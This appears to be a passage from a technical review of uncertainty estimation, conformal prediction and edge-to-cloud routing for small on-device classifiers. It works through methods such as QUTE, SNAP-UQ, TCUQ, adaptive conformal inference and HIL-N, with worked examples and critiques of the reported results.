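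QUTE's advantage depends on how severe the corruption is. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, QUTE and plain softmax with temperature scaling both had an AUPRC of 0.30 at the mildest level, so QUTE gave no better warning of slight degradation. At the most severe level, QUTE reached 0.78 and temperature-scaled softmax reached 0.61. Temperature scaling left plain softmax's AUPRC at 0.52 on speech and lowered it from 0.54 to 0.47 on digits.

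The test may also have been unfair to Monte Carlo dropout, because Ghanathe and Wilton only tried thresholds 0.1 apart, which makes it hard to detect changes in a score that is always low. On a harder set of photographs, dropout's median confidence fell from 0.345 on clean images to 0.27 on corrupted ones, a change they consider too small to detect. QUTE's median confidence fell from 0.69 to 0.57. Dropout's fall was proportionally larger, at 22% against 17%.

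### Judging a single answer

Routing requires judging each answer separately, and QUTE's advantage over plain softmax at this varies by dataset. AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.87 on digits and from 0.84 to 0.86 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.90 to 0.91 on speech, where switching to QUTE would barely change which clips a device defers.

A score can be useful for detecting a drop in accuracy across many predictions but poor for judging single answers, because averaging removes most of the variation between predictions. Suppose corruption lowers average confidence from 0.85 to 0.75, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.20. If the scores are normally distributed, a random corrupted input has lower confidence than a random clean one only about 64% of the time. The average of 100 scores has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the same drop is five standard deviations and easy to detect.

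The large gain on digits is the least certain of the three. Ghanathe and Wilton report an F1 score of 0.910 for the plain digit network and 0.937 with temperature scaling. Temperature scaling cannot change a network's answers, so the two figures must come from different training runs. The difference between them is nearly as large as the difference between the plain network and QUTE, which scored 0.941. Part of QUTE's advantage on digits may therefore come from comparing it with a poorly trained network.

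### Why detectors of unknown classes miss corrupted inputs

G-ODIN is designed to reject out-of-distribution inputs, which belong to none of the classes the model knows. To widen the gap between known and unknown classes, it splits the confidence score into two parts during training and slightly alters each input before classifying it. This works well on a large enough network. With ResNet-8, G-ODIN separated correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.88 for plain softmax and 0.91 for QUTE.

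Ghanathe and Wilton found that G-ODIN stayed overconfident on corrupted inputs. On corrupted speech, its AUPRC for detecting accuracy drops was 0.37, the lowest of any method and well below plain softmax. G-ODIN is designed to detect inputs that belong to no known class. A foggy photograph of a truck keeps many of the features that identify trucks, so a detector of this kind is unlikely to reject it.

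The goals are also different. A device should always reject an unknown object, because every available answer is wrong, but it should accept a slightly noisy image of a truck if the network still recognises it. A detector that flagged every unusual input would cause many needless deferrals.

G-ODIN also had trouble with unknown classes on the smallest networks. Its AUROC for telling digits from pictures of clothing was 0.40, worse than chance. Training it for 30 more epochs improved the result by 55%, so undertraining explains part of the failure. Plain softmax had an AUROC of 0.07 on the same test, which means the digit network was usually more confident about a shirt or a shoe than about a digit it had classified correctly.

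### SNAP-UQ: checking one layer against the next

Noise may disturb a network's internal activations even when the final softmax output still looks confident. SNAP-UQ, which Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *SNAP-UQ*, propose, looks for such disturbances at two points in the network. At each point, a small added predictor uses a compressed version of one layer's activations to estimate the next layer's. For every channel $i$ of layer $\ell$, it gives an expected value $\mu_{\ell,i}$ and a typical spread $\sigma_{\ell,i}$. The surprise score compares these with the real activations $a_{\ell,i}$:

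$$S = \sum_{\ell} w_\ell \, \frac{1}{d_\ell} \sum_{i=1}^{d_\ell} \left( \frac{a_{\ell,i} - \mu_{\ell,i}}{\sigma_{\ell,i}} \right)^2$$

Here $d_\ell$ is the number of channels and the weights $w_\ell$ sum to 1. Suppose a layer has three channels with expected values of 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0 and spreads of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. Activations of 1.1, 0.4 and 2.5 are 0.5, 1 and 1 spreads from their expected values, so the score is 0.75. Activations of 1.6, 0.1 and 1.0 are 3, 4 and 2 spreads away, and the score rises to 9.7.

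A final formula, fitted in advance on labelled examples, converts $S$ into an uncertainty between 0 and 1. The formula can also use the softmax confidence and the gap between the top two probabilities. The labelled examples include corrupted and unknown inputs, so the result may depend on how closely these examples resemble the faults that occur in use.

Lamaakal and colleagues report an AUPRC for detecting drops of 0.66 on digits and 0.65 on speech. On digits, the alarm came a median of 24 inputs after a drop began, compared with 42 for plain softmax. On speech, the medians were 41 and 67. For single answers, the AUROC was 0.90 on digits, 0.94 on speech and 0.87 on CIFAR-10, at least as high as that of any other method they compared.

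The overhead reported for SNAP-UQ is implausible. On the smaller board, adding SNAP-UQ to the speech network reduced its running time from 170 milliseconds to 113 and also reduced its flash use. Adding computation to a network cannot make it a third faster. According to a note to the results, the compiler merged some operations in the SNAP-UQ version, so the two builds probably differed in other ways, and the true overhead is unknown.

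The paper estimates less than 2% extra arithmetic and a few tens of kilobytes of flash. But its own formula gives between 17 KB and 264 KB for two pairs of predictors at the layer sizes it lists, and the upper figure exceeds the smaller board's total flash.

### TCUQ: consistency over time

The same group's other method looks for instability from one input to the next. In Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *TCUQ*, the device compares each input with the ones received one, two and four steps earlier. It combines four signals:

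- how much the class probabilities have changed
- how much the network's final features have changed
- how often the predicted class has changed
- how low the current confidence and the gap between the top two probabilities are

A formula fitted in advance combines these into one uncertainty score, and a further step sets the threshold for rejecting answers. Storing 32 features and 10 probabilities for 16 inputs, at one byte each, takes 672 bytes. The method needs no extra pass through the network.

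TCUQ's AUPRC for detecting accuracy drops was 0.66 on digits and 0.63 on speech. Its AUROC for single answers was 0.88 on digits, 0.92 on speech and 0.87 on CIFAR-10. These are slightly higher than QUTE's figures, but the TCUQ paper doesn't include QUTE in its tables.

The test streams were also unlike a real sensor's output, because Lamaakal and colleagues made them by joining clean, corrupted and unknown examples from benchmark datasets. Neighbouring examples in such a stream may be unrelated, whereas a real camera usually sees nearly the same scene from one frame to the next. Results on unrelated images can't show how useful consistency is on real video.

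In real use, consistent predictions could be misleading. A camera with a fogged lens may give the same wrong answer in every frame. When Mitra and colleagues gradually degraded image sequences, the small network's predictions changed less often while accuracy fell, so three of TCUQ's four signals could have indicated low uncertainty. Conversely, a genuine change, such as a wearer starting to run, would look like uncertainty.

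### Have other researchers reproduced these results?

ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, accepted Lamaakal and colleagues' *SNAP-UQ* for 2026 after peer review. Their code is public on GitHub under the name Ism-ail11, but nobody outside the group appears to have published a reproduction. It is unclear whether anyone else has repeated the TCUQ tests.

The comparisons in both papers have a more serious problem. All 42 AUROC values in the SNAP-UQ paper for seven competing methods, including QUTE, match Ghanathe and Wilton's published values to the last digit. Networks retrained from scratch would almost never reproduce so many results exactly. In the TCUQ paper, all 48 results for competing methods in the two main detection tables also match.

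The figures match, so the values probably came from the earlier paper, not from new tests. But the new methods ran under different conditions. Lamaakal and colleagues report 99.0% accuracy on clean digits for the SNAP-UQ tests, while Ghanathe and Wilton's plain network reached about 91%. The two teams also corrupted the speech clips differently. SNAP-UQ's apparent lead over QUTE, 0.90 against 0.87 on digits, could therefore come from a better network or easier data.

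TCUQ's reported savings are inconsistent too. The paper reports that TCUQ was 43% faster than the early-exit ensemble on speech and 29% faster on CIFAR-10, both on the larger board, but elsewhere it gives the saving on that board as 27%.

Both ideas remain reasonable. A fair test would run plain softmax, QUTE, SNAP-UQ and TCUQ on the same trained network, compiled the same way, using recordings from a sensor that actually degrades.

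### Detecting events on a wearable

Jia and colleagues' 2024 framework, UR2M, does without an ensemble by changing what the network outputs. For each event, such as chewing or an abnormal heartbeat, the network produces two numbers. One, $\alpha$, represents the evidence that the event is happening, and the other, $\beta$, the evidence that it is not. The probability of the event $p$ and the uncertainty $u$ are

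$$p = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{\alpha + \beta}$$

Evidential deep learning needs one pass and only a few extra operations. With $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, the probability is 0.75 and the uncertainty is 0.5. With $\alpha = 30$ and $\beta = 10$, the probability is still 0.75, but the uncertainty is 0.05. A softmax output would be the same in both cases.

The network has a shallow, a medium and a deep stage, and stops at the first one where the uncertainty is low enough. Detectors for different events share all the layers except their small output heads. Jia and colleagues tested the framework on sounds recorded in the ear, spoken keywords and heartbeats, and measured its speed on two STM32 boards. On the smaller board, the framework needed 49 KB of working memory and 142 KB of flash, compared with 75 KB and 280 KB for a five-network ensemble. Its uncertainty estimates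 were about as good as the ensemble's.

The framework's best time on that board was 83 milliseconds, against 717 for the ensemble. That time is for an uncertainty threshold so loose that every input can stop at the shallow stage, the least accurate one. On the in-ear recordings, accuracy was 83% at the shallow stage and 91% at the deep one. Without early stopping, the framework was about 4.6 times as fast as the ensemble, roughly what we would expect from running one network instead of five.

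The energy saving also shrinks when the sensor is included. The framework used as little as 13.9 millijoules per prediction, compared with 116 for the ensemble, but recording one second of audio on the same board took another 81 millijoules. If these amounts add up, the total falls from about 197 to 95 millijoules, so the framework reduces energy use by a factor of about two instead of eight.

Jia, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *A cascade framework for on-device uncertainty-aware event detection on microcontrollers*, extended the work to motion data from smartwatches. Their framework was 92.5% accurate, compared with 92.4% for the five-network ensemble. 8-bit quantization reduced accuracy by at most 1%, but the researchers left its effect on the uncertainty estimates to future work.

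The evidence on sensor faults is much thinner. Both papers show one recording of chewing, with parts of the signal set to zero or covered by random noise. Of the eight versions shown, the framework labelled seven correctly and an ordinary softmax network three. The framework appropriately gave its one mistake the maximum uncertainty of 1.0. A threshold of 0.5 would have rejected that mistake, but also three of the correct answers, which had uncertainties between 0.53 and 0.74. The 2026 paper describes this as an illustration, not a quantitative test.

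### Choosing a measure

For routing on a very small device, plain softmax is a sensible starting point, especially when the edge model already ranks its answers well, as on speech. QUTE is worth its small overhead if the device also needs to warn of a failing sensor. An engineer with time to spare but little room for extra training work could try two separately trained networks. No method in the table has proven useful on a large set of real sensor faults.

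| Measure | Cost on a microcontroller | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | Nothing extra | Many single errors on speech | Confident errors under noise, and many drops in accuracy |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One full pass per sample, and software that supports dropout | Some single errors on CIFAR-10 | Drops on digits; it also lowers the accuracy of the smallest networks |
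| Deep ensemble | Storage and a full pass for each member | Inputs on which the members disagree | Faults that mislead every member in the same way |
| Ensemble sharing most weights | About 1% more storage and one more pass per member | Rotated, noisy and unfamiliar images, on average | Unknown for single errors |
| Early-exit ensemble | One pass, but large extra layers | Drops on digits, as well as QUTE does | Little specific to it; it is often too large to fit |
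| QUTE | 8–14 KB more flash and 2–16% more time | Drops caused by severe corruption | Mild corruption; on speech, almost the same single errors as softmax |
| G-ODIN | Extra processing of each input | Unknown classes, on larger networks | Corrupted inputs |
| Evidential outputs | One pass and a few extra operations | Inputs with little evidence for any answer | Unknown for real faults, as the only test used one recording |
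| SNAP-UQ | One pass, but the true extra cost is unclear | Unusual changes between layers | Faults that leave those changes looking normal |
| TCUQ | Under 1 KB for stored values and no extra pass | Answers that change from one input to the next | Steady faults that produce the same wrong answer |

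## Can a device guarantee how often it is wrong?

A device can limit how often it is wrong, but only while its inputs resemble the examples used to set its threshold. Conformal prediction provides this limit for any model, even a badly overconfident one. Sensor drift breaks the guarantee, and the best-established fixes need correct labels, which a device in use rarely gets.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

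Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. The most common version, split conformal prediction, uses labelled examples that the model did not see in training. Researchers call them the calibration set, although the term refers neither to confidence calibration nor to sensor calibration. With 499 of these examples and a 10% error rate, the procedure has four steps:

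1. Run the model on each calibration example and compute a score that is high when the model did badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct class.
2. Sort the 499 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score at position $\lceil (499 + 1) \times (1 - 0.1) \rceil = 450$ as the threshold.
4. For a new input, compute the same score for every class, and put each class that scores at or below the threshold into the set.

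If the 450th smallest score is 0.92, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.08. Probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 give a set of two classes, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 give a set of one.

With the new input's score for its correct class, there are 500 scores in total. If all 500 come from the same conditions, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest. The probability that it is among the lowest 450 is 450/500, so the set contains the correct class at least 90% of the time. The share of inputs whose set contains the correct class is called coverage.

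The argument doesn't require an accurate or well-calibrated model. A poor model gets a high threshold and large sets, and Huang (2026) points out in a doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, that small models' sets can become uninformative for this reason. A base station can still use a set of several labels, for example by probing every beam direction that might reach a phone. But a device that needs one answer would have to defer whenever the set holds more than one label.

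### How drift breaks the guarantee

The 500 scores have to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Formally, $W_1, \dots, W_m$ are exchangeable if $(W_1, \dots, W_m)$ has the same distribution as $(W_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, W_{\sigma(m)})$ for every permutation $\sigma$ (Fang, 2026, *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*). Scores from independent readings taken under the same conditions are exchangeable, but if the sensor drifts after the engineer collects the calibration set, they no longer are, because the newest scores tend to be the highest.

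Suppose a thermometer's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 °C. An interval of 1.645 °C on either side of the reading contains the true temperature 90% of the time. If the thermometer's zero point then drifts by 1 °C, the same interval contains the true temperature 74% of the time, and after a drift of 2 °C, only 36%. The interval stays as wide as before, so the device's output does not show the change.

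*OmniST* (Vashishtha, 2026) measured a similar loss of coverage on real data, using a model that forecasts fine-particle pollution at 37 monitoring stations in Delhi. The threshold was set on data from the first half of 2023 and tested on the second half, with a target of 90% coverage. The intervals contained the measured value 76% of the time overall and 50% of the time in the last third of the year. Forecasting had become much harder, and the model's average error rose from about 11 micrograms per cubic metre in August to 70 in November. Delhi's air had changed, not the instruments, but a threshold fixed in advance fails in the same way when the instruments change.

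### An average over what?

Ordinary conformal coverage is an average over inputs. If 90% of a camera's pictures are clear and the prediction sets cover 97% of those, covering only 27% of the foggy ones still gives 90% overall. Vashishtha found that coverage for road-traffic sensors the model had not seen in training averaged 92%, but ranged from 73% at one sensor to 98% at another. Giving each group of sensors its own threshold raised coverage in the worst group from 80% to 86%, still short of the target.

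No method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without strong assumptions about the data, unless its prediction sets are too large to be useful. Guaranteeing coverage within each group of inputs is a practical compromise if the device can tell which group an input belongs to and the engineer has labelled examples from each group.

Coverage is also an average over the calibration sets that an engineer might have drawn, so a device calibrated on one particular set can have higher or lower coverage than that average. With 499 independent calibration examples, the device's actual coverage lies between about 87% and 93% in 95 cases out of 100.

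For routing, the error rate on the inputs the device accepts matters more than the error rate on all inputs, because the device acts only on those it accepts. Suppose it processes 1,000 inputs and 90% of its prediction sets contain the correct label, so 100 sets miss it. If the device accepts the 400 inputs whose sets hold one label, and 80 of the misses are among them, then 20% of the accepted answers are wrong, even though the 90% guarantee still holds.

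### Bounding the errors among accepted answers

*RACE-AIMC* (Yousuf and Lueker-Boden, 2026) guarantees the error rate among accepted answers directly, using only ordinary binomial statistics. It studies analog chips, which multiply numbers inside the memory that stores a network's weights. These chips save energy, but electrical noise and faulty cells distort the results. The device accepts an answer if the gap between the top two logits is large enough, and otherwise defers to a digital processor.

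They chose the threshold on 2,000 labelled images, then fixed it and ran the device once on 5,000 others. In one run, the device accepted 3,545 images and got about 203 of them wrong, or 5.7%. The true error rate could be higher, so they computed the largest rate at which so few errors would still have a 5% chance of occurring. That rate was 6.4%, below their 10% limit. Using separate images matters because a threshold usually looks better on the images used to choose it.

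The bound stayed under 10% in all five runs, with a mean of 7.8%, and the device answered about 71% of images itself. On another 10,000 test images, 7.5% of accepted answers were wrong. Using the largest softmax probability instead of the logit gap changed almost nothing.

The threshold had been chosen for an 8% error rate to make the final check likely to succeed. When the target was 10% from the start, only three of the five runs passed. Meeting the guarantee on noisy hardware also meant accepting fewer images. With only the three worst simulated chips available, the device accepted about 6% of images, and four of the five runs passed.

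All the noise came from the simulated chips, and the CIFAR-10 photographs were clean. The check assumes that the 5,000 images and the device's later inputs are exchangeable, so a camera fault after deployment would invalidate the bound.

### Keeping only the inputs that the cloud model would approve

Huang and colleagues guarantee something different in their method for cascades. An edge model produces a set of labels, and the device keeps the input only if a test on reference data indicates that a larger model in the cloud would find the set adequate. Let $\Gamma(x)$ be the edge model's set for input $x$ and $p^*(y \mid x)$ the cloud model's probability for label $y$. The cloud model's probability for the whole set is

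$$C^*(x) = \sum_{y \in \Gamma(x)} p^*(y \mid x)$$

If the set contains "cat" and "dog", and the cloud model gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30, then $C^*$ is their sum, 0.85. This set would meet a requirement of 0.80. The engineer also chooses $\delta$, the share of kept inputs whose sets may, on average, fail the requirement.

The device can't compute $C^*$ for a new input without sending it to the cloud, so the engineer prepares an estimate in advance. In the experiments, the procedure went as follows:

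1. Before deployment, run 700 reference inputs through the cloud model and record $C^*$ for each.
2. Use 200 of them to train a small predictor that estimates $C^*$ from the probability the edge model gives to its own set.
3. In use, collect 100 new inputs, mix them with the other 500 reference inputs, and sort all 600 by estimated $C^*$.
4. Remove inputs one at a time, starting with the lowest estimate. After each removal, estimate the share of failures among the new inputs that are left.
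5. Stop when this share is at or below $\delta$. Keep the new inputs that are left and defer those removed.

The estimate in step 4 uses the reference inputs, whose $C^*$ the device knows:

$$\text{estimated failure share} = \frac{100}{501} \times \frac{1 + \text{failing reference inputs left}}{\text{new inputs left}}$$

Suppose $\delta$ is 0.25, and at some point 70 failing reference inputs and 60 new inputs are left. The estimated share is 0.236, so the device keeps those 60 and defers the other 40. The proof doesn't need an accurate predictor, since a poor one only makes the device defer more inputs.

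Huang and colleagues compared this procedure with a plain confidence threshold on three tasks. They required each set to have a cloud probability of at least 0.80 and varied the target share of passing sets from 60% to 95%. The plain threshold deferred an input if its largest softmax probability was below the target share.

| Task | Edge model | Cloud model | Edge model's confidence | Plain threshold | Conformal test |
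|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | WideResNet-40-2 | Bayesian version of the same network | Far too high | Generally missed the target | Met it |
| Type of radio signal, 24 classes | Recurrent network, 15,000 parameters | Transformer, 277,000 parameters | Less well calibrated than the cloud model | Missed the target | Met it |
| Multiple-choice questions on telecoms | Qwen2-1.5B | Qwen2-7B | Slightly too low | Met the target | Met it with fewer deferrals |

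On CIFAR-100, ordinary conformal prediction enlarged the overconfident edge model's sets, but too many still did not meet the requirement. Without deferral, even a version that adapts the threshold to each input produced adequate sets for only 71% to 79% of inputs. In the question-answering task, at a 75% target, the conformal test reduced the deferral rate by about 60% compared with the plain threshold, but its sets were about 20% larger.

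The plain threshold was a weak baseline. Setting it equal to the target share makes sense only if the model is well calibrated, and even then the largest softmax probability measures the chance that one label is right, not the quality of a set. An engineer could have tuned the threshold on the same 700 reference inputs. The conformal test is close to a tuned threshold, since its predictor uses only the probability that the edge model gives to its set. Its advantage probably comes more from the proof and from how it chooses the cut-off than from telling good inputs from bad ones.

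The guarantee has two main limits. First, it is based on the cloud model's probabilities, not the true labels. If the cloud model gives a wrong set a probability of 0.9, the set passes, and sensor noise can cause errors in the cloud model as well as the edge model. Second, the guarantee is loose even when the cloud model is perfectly calibrated. If 75% of kept sets pass at 0.80, it ensures only that about 60% of kept sets contain the correct label, though the real figure would usually be higher.

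The guarantee also needs the reference inputs and the new inputs to be exchangeable. The radio dataset covers signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 30 decibels, but Huang and colleagues used only the signals at 0 decibels. Their test therefore shows that the method works on noisy inputs when the reference data are equally noisy, but not what happens when a device with reference data from 0 decibels moves somewhere with a weaker signal. They didn't test any other shift in the three tasks either, and left that to future work.

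Processing inputs in batches of 100 is also awkward for a device that must respond immediately. The procedure works on one input at a time, but the guarantee then means less, because a deferred input counts as a success. A device that kept half of its inputs, half of them wrongly, would have an average failure share of 25% and meet the target.

### Distilling calibration into credal sets

The same group also has a method for devices that can't reach the cloud. In *Distilling Calibration via Conformalized Credal Inference*, Huang, Park and colleagues (2025) use the cloud model only before deployment, to learn how far the edge model's probabilities usually are from the cloud model's. The engineer runs both models on unlabelled inputs and measures the distance between their outputs for each one. With 499 inputs and a 90% target, the 450th smallest distance becomes the radius.

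In use, the device considers every probability distribution within that radius of the edge model's output. This collection, called a credal set, contains the cloud model's distribution for at least 90% of exchangeable inputs. The device can treat a large credal set as a reason not to trust its own answer.

The device can also turn the credal set back into one distribution. Suppose the edge model gives three classes probabilities of 0.80, 0.13 and 0.07, and across the set these range over 0.50–0.90, 0.05–0.40 and 0.02–0.20. The lowest values add up to 0.57, which is 0.43 short of 1, and the widths of the ranges add up to 0.93. The method therefore raises each class from its lowest value by 0.43/0.93, or 46%, of the width of its range, so that the total is 1. The leading class ends up at 0.68 instead of 0.80, so the device is less confident than before.

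On three classes of CIFAR-10, this lowered ECE by about 4 percentage points without reducing accuracy. It lowered ECE by about 5 points on a three-class task that compares pairs of English sentences. More accurate edge models had smaller credal sets, while coverage stayed close to 90% for all of them.

Both tasks have unusually few classes. One way to find the ranges is to check every distribution on a grid with steps of 0.01. That grid has 5,151 distributions for three classes but about four trillion for ten, so with ten classes a device would need to sample distributions instead. The corrected probabilities depend only on the edge model's original ones and a fixed radius, so by the earlier argument about recalibration, they are unlikely to rank right answers above wrong ones much better than the originals do. The paper doesn't measure ranking. Here too, the researchers left performance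 under distribution shift to future work.

### Weighting the calibration examples

If an engineer knows how conditions have changed, they can correct the threshold by weighting the calibration examples. Suppose 80% of a camera's calibration pictures were clear and 20% foggy, but half of the pictures it takes now are foggy. Each clear example gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each foggy one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The threshold becomes the score that covers 90% of the total weight, including the new input's weight, instead of 90% of the examples. Foggy pictures tend to have higher scores, so the threshold rises and the prediction sets grow.

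The guarantee survives if the weights are exactly right. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, gives the price of estimating them. If $w$ is the true weight and $\hat{w}$ the estimate, coverage is at least

$$1 - \alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|w - \hat{w}|$$

where $\alpha$ is the target error rate and the average is over the original conditions. With an average error of 0.1 in the weights, a 90% guarantee becomes an 85% one.

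Weights can't help with conditions that are missing from the calibration set. If it contains only clear pictures, reweighting them can't show how often the model is wrong in fog. Estimating the weights from unlabelled readings also requires assumptions about the shift. For example, a gas sensor might encounter two gases equally often and drift until each gas produces the readings that the other used to. The overall mix of readings stays the same, so unlabelled data show no change, but a model that used to identify both gases correctly now gets every answer wrong.

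Choi tested weighting on a public dataset of real gas-sensor drift, with 13,910 measurements of six gases in ten batches. The model was trained and calibrated on examples from the first seven batches. Choi estimated the weights for each later batch from its unlabelled measurements and used the labels only to check the result. With a target of 90%, the sets contained the correct gas 91.1% of the time in batch 9 and 91.3% in batch 10. When Choi also used the weights to adjust the model's class probabilities, which makes the sets smaller, coverage dropped to 74.0% in batch 9 and 83.0% in batch 10.

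This evidence is encouraging because it comes from sensors that really drifted, but Choi analysed stored data with an ensemble of decision trees rather than running the method on a device. The method also depends on how much the readings reveal about the shift. In a simulated task where the inputs carried no information about how the outcomes had changed, coverage was only 73% with weighting and 49% with the extra adjustment. Without labels, an engineer can't tell which of these situations a device is in.

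### Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, corrects the threshold from the device's own mistakes. It replaces the fixed error rate $\alpha$ with a working level $\alpha_t$ that changes after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - Z_t)$$

Here $Z_t$ is 1 if the set missed the correct label and 0 if it contained it, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a target of 0.1 and a step of 0.02, one miss lowers the working level from 0.1 to 0.082. In the example with 499 calibration points, the threshold moves from the 450th smallest score to the 459th, so the next set is larger. Each correct set raises the level by 0.002, so nine correct sets undo one miss. After six misses in a row from the starting point, the level is below zero and the set contains every label, so it can't miss.

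This produces a guarantee without any assumption about drift. After $\tau$ predictions, the share of misses is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{\alpha + \gamma}{\gamma \tau}$$

With the same numbers, this is $0.1 + 6/\tau$, or 16% after 100 predictions and 10.6% after 1,000.

Vashishtha tried this on the Delhi data, alone and with a rolling window, which recomputes the threshold from recent errors only.

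| Method | Coverage overall | Coverage in the last third of the year | Average width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 76% | 50% | 95 |
| Rolling window | 84% | 80% | 127 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 85% | 91% | 139 |
| Both | 89% | 96% | 170 |

The combination came close to the 90% target overall, but its intervals were 78% wider. Much of the widening was unavoidable because the forecasts had become less accurate.

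Good long-run coverage doesn't make each prediction set informative. A device could achieve 90% coverage while ignoring its sensor, by including every label nine times out of ten and none the tenth time. The average can also hide a recent failure. If the miss rate is 5% for 180 days and then 60% for a week, the average over the whole period is only about 7%.

Fang proved that no method can keep the miss rate of every set below the target under arbitrary drift, unless the sets are unbounded, because the device builds each set before the outcome is known and the drift may arrive at that moment. Fang's alternative adds a safety margin to the count of misses and updates the level more cautiously. With high probability, the true average miss rate then stays below the target at every point in time, not just in the long run. A similar guarantee for the most recent period gives informative sets only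 when the window is long. Fang tested both on simulated data.

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, propose another approach, DriftOCP, which tests for drift and updates its calibration set accordingly. They evaluate it by adding up the gap between actual and target coverage at each moment, so coverage above the target at one time can't cancel out coverage below it at another. For both sudden and gradual drift, this total is within a logarithmic factor of the lowest that any method could achieve. The proof assumes that successive data points are independent, but neighbouring camera frames are not.

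### Where the labels come from

Adaptive conformal inference needs $Z_t$, which the device can compute only if it receives the correct answer after each prediction. DriftOCP also needs the answer each time. A pollution forecaster gets it when the station later measures the value that was forecast. But if the station's sensor drifts, the intervals adapt until they cover its wrong readings at the target rate.

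A classifier on a wristband or camera usually doesn't receive the correct labels for its inputs. When it defers an input to a larger model, that model's output can stand in for the label. The classifier has no such substitute for the inputs it accepts, where undetected mistakes matter most.

Some methods try to do without labels. *TCUQ*, the microcontroller method of Lamaakal and colleagues, uses a conformal step to decide when to abstain. A threshold set this way can control how many inputs a device rejects, but without labels to show which answers were wrong, it can't guarantee the error rate among the rest. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes an earlier method that scales the scores by the model's entropy on unlabelled test inputs, to make prediction sets larger when the model is less certain. This depends on the model becoming less certain when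 its inputs get worse, which small networks don't always do.

The remaining option is to collect a few new labels on purpose. Gas sensors need periodic calibration anyway, because they lose sensitivity, their baseline moves and their responses to different gases change. *Online gas classification at the edge* (2026) describes a chip that can relearn its gas categories on the device after a few exposures to reference gases. The same exposures could be used to set a new conformal threshold. A 10% error rate requires at least nine labeled exposures. With eight, the threshold would be the ninth-smallest score, which does not exist, so the prediction set would have to include every label.

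Nine examples give 90% coverage on average over all the sets of nine that an engineer might collect, but for any one set there is about a 13% chance that the device's actual coverage is below 80%. The guarantee also applies only to gases like those in the test, and pure reference gas in a chamber may give quite different readings from a mixture in a kitchen or a factory.

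## Can a device correct its routing while it runs?

A running device can change the threshold for accepting an answer, the edge model's weights, and the sensor's settings. Learning a threshold takes little computation and has proven guarantees, but these assume that the larger model is always right. Adapting the weights can recover some accuracy, but it often makes the model more overconfident. Choosing better camera settings has produced the largest gains in accuracy, because it improves the input to both models.

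### Learning a threshold from one-sided feedback

Adaptive conformal inference corrects a threshold too, but it needs the right answer after every prediction. A device in a cascade can compare its answer with the larger model's only when it defers. If its threshold is too low, it accepts nearly everything and gets almost no evidence of its mistakes. It therefore has to defer some inputs it would otherwise accept, to check its answers.

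Researchers judge such a method by its regret, which is its total cost minus the total cost of the best fixed threshold, chosen with hindsight:

$$R_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ell_t(\theta_t)\right] - \min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ell_t(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_t(\theta)$ is the loss from using threshold $\theta$ on input $t$. As in the basic routing rule, the loss is $b$ for a deferral and 1 for accepting a wrong answer. If regret grows more slowly than the number of inputs $n$, the average extra loss per input shrinks towards zero.

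HIL-N, a 2023 algorithm by Moothedath and colleagues, gives every possible threshold a weight and draws one at random for each input, favouring those with more weight. With a small probability $\epsilon$, it defers the input regardless of the threshold, to check the device's answer. It then estimates a loss for each threshold and multiplies the threshold's weight by $e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The estimated loss is $b$ for a threshold that would have deferred the input. For a threshold that would have accepted it, the loss is $1/\epsilon$ if a check shows that the answer was wrong, and 0 otherwise.

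Suppose there are only three thresholds, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, each with a starting weight of 1. The deferral cost is 0.3, the device checks one input in five, and $\eta$ is 0.5.

| Confidence | Check | Costs charged to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | None | 0, 0, 0.3 | 1, 1, 0.86 |
| 0.60 | None | 0, 0.3, 0.3 | 1, 0.86, 0.74 |
| 0.75 | Answer was wrong | 5, 5, 0.3 | 0.08, 0.07, 0.64 |

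The device has a 38% chance of drawing the threshold of 0.5 after two inputs and a 10% chance after the third. The wrong answer adds a loss of 5 instead of 1 because the device checks only a fifth of its inputs, so each error it finds stands for about five. The algorithm ignores the larger model's answers to ordinary deferrals when it updates the losses of thresholds that would have accepted those inputs. This keeps the estimated losses correct on average, but it wastes labels the device already has.

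The regret of HIL-N is at most

$$3n^{2/3}\left(\frac{b \ln(1/\lambda)}{2}\right)^{1/3}$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest gap between two different confidence values. With 8-bit confidence scores and a deferral cost of 0.5, that is about 0.16 per input over 10,000 inputs and 0.03 over a million.

In practice the algorithm did better than this. A 0.5 MB network correctly classified 43% of 3,925 photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The total penalties below count 1 for each wrong answer and 0.5 for each deferral.

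| Rule | Images deferred | Wrong answers accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 2,230 | 2,230 |
| Defer everything | 3,925 | 0 | 1,963 |
| Best fixed threshold | 2,588 | 303 | 1,597 |
| HIL-N | 3,056 | 191 | 1,719 |

The regret was 122, and the formula's upper bound is about 830. But when deferral carried a high penalty, HIL-N could have a higher total loss than accepting every prediction, because it kept deferring some to check them.

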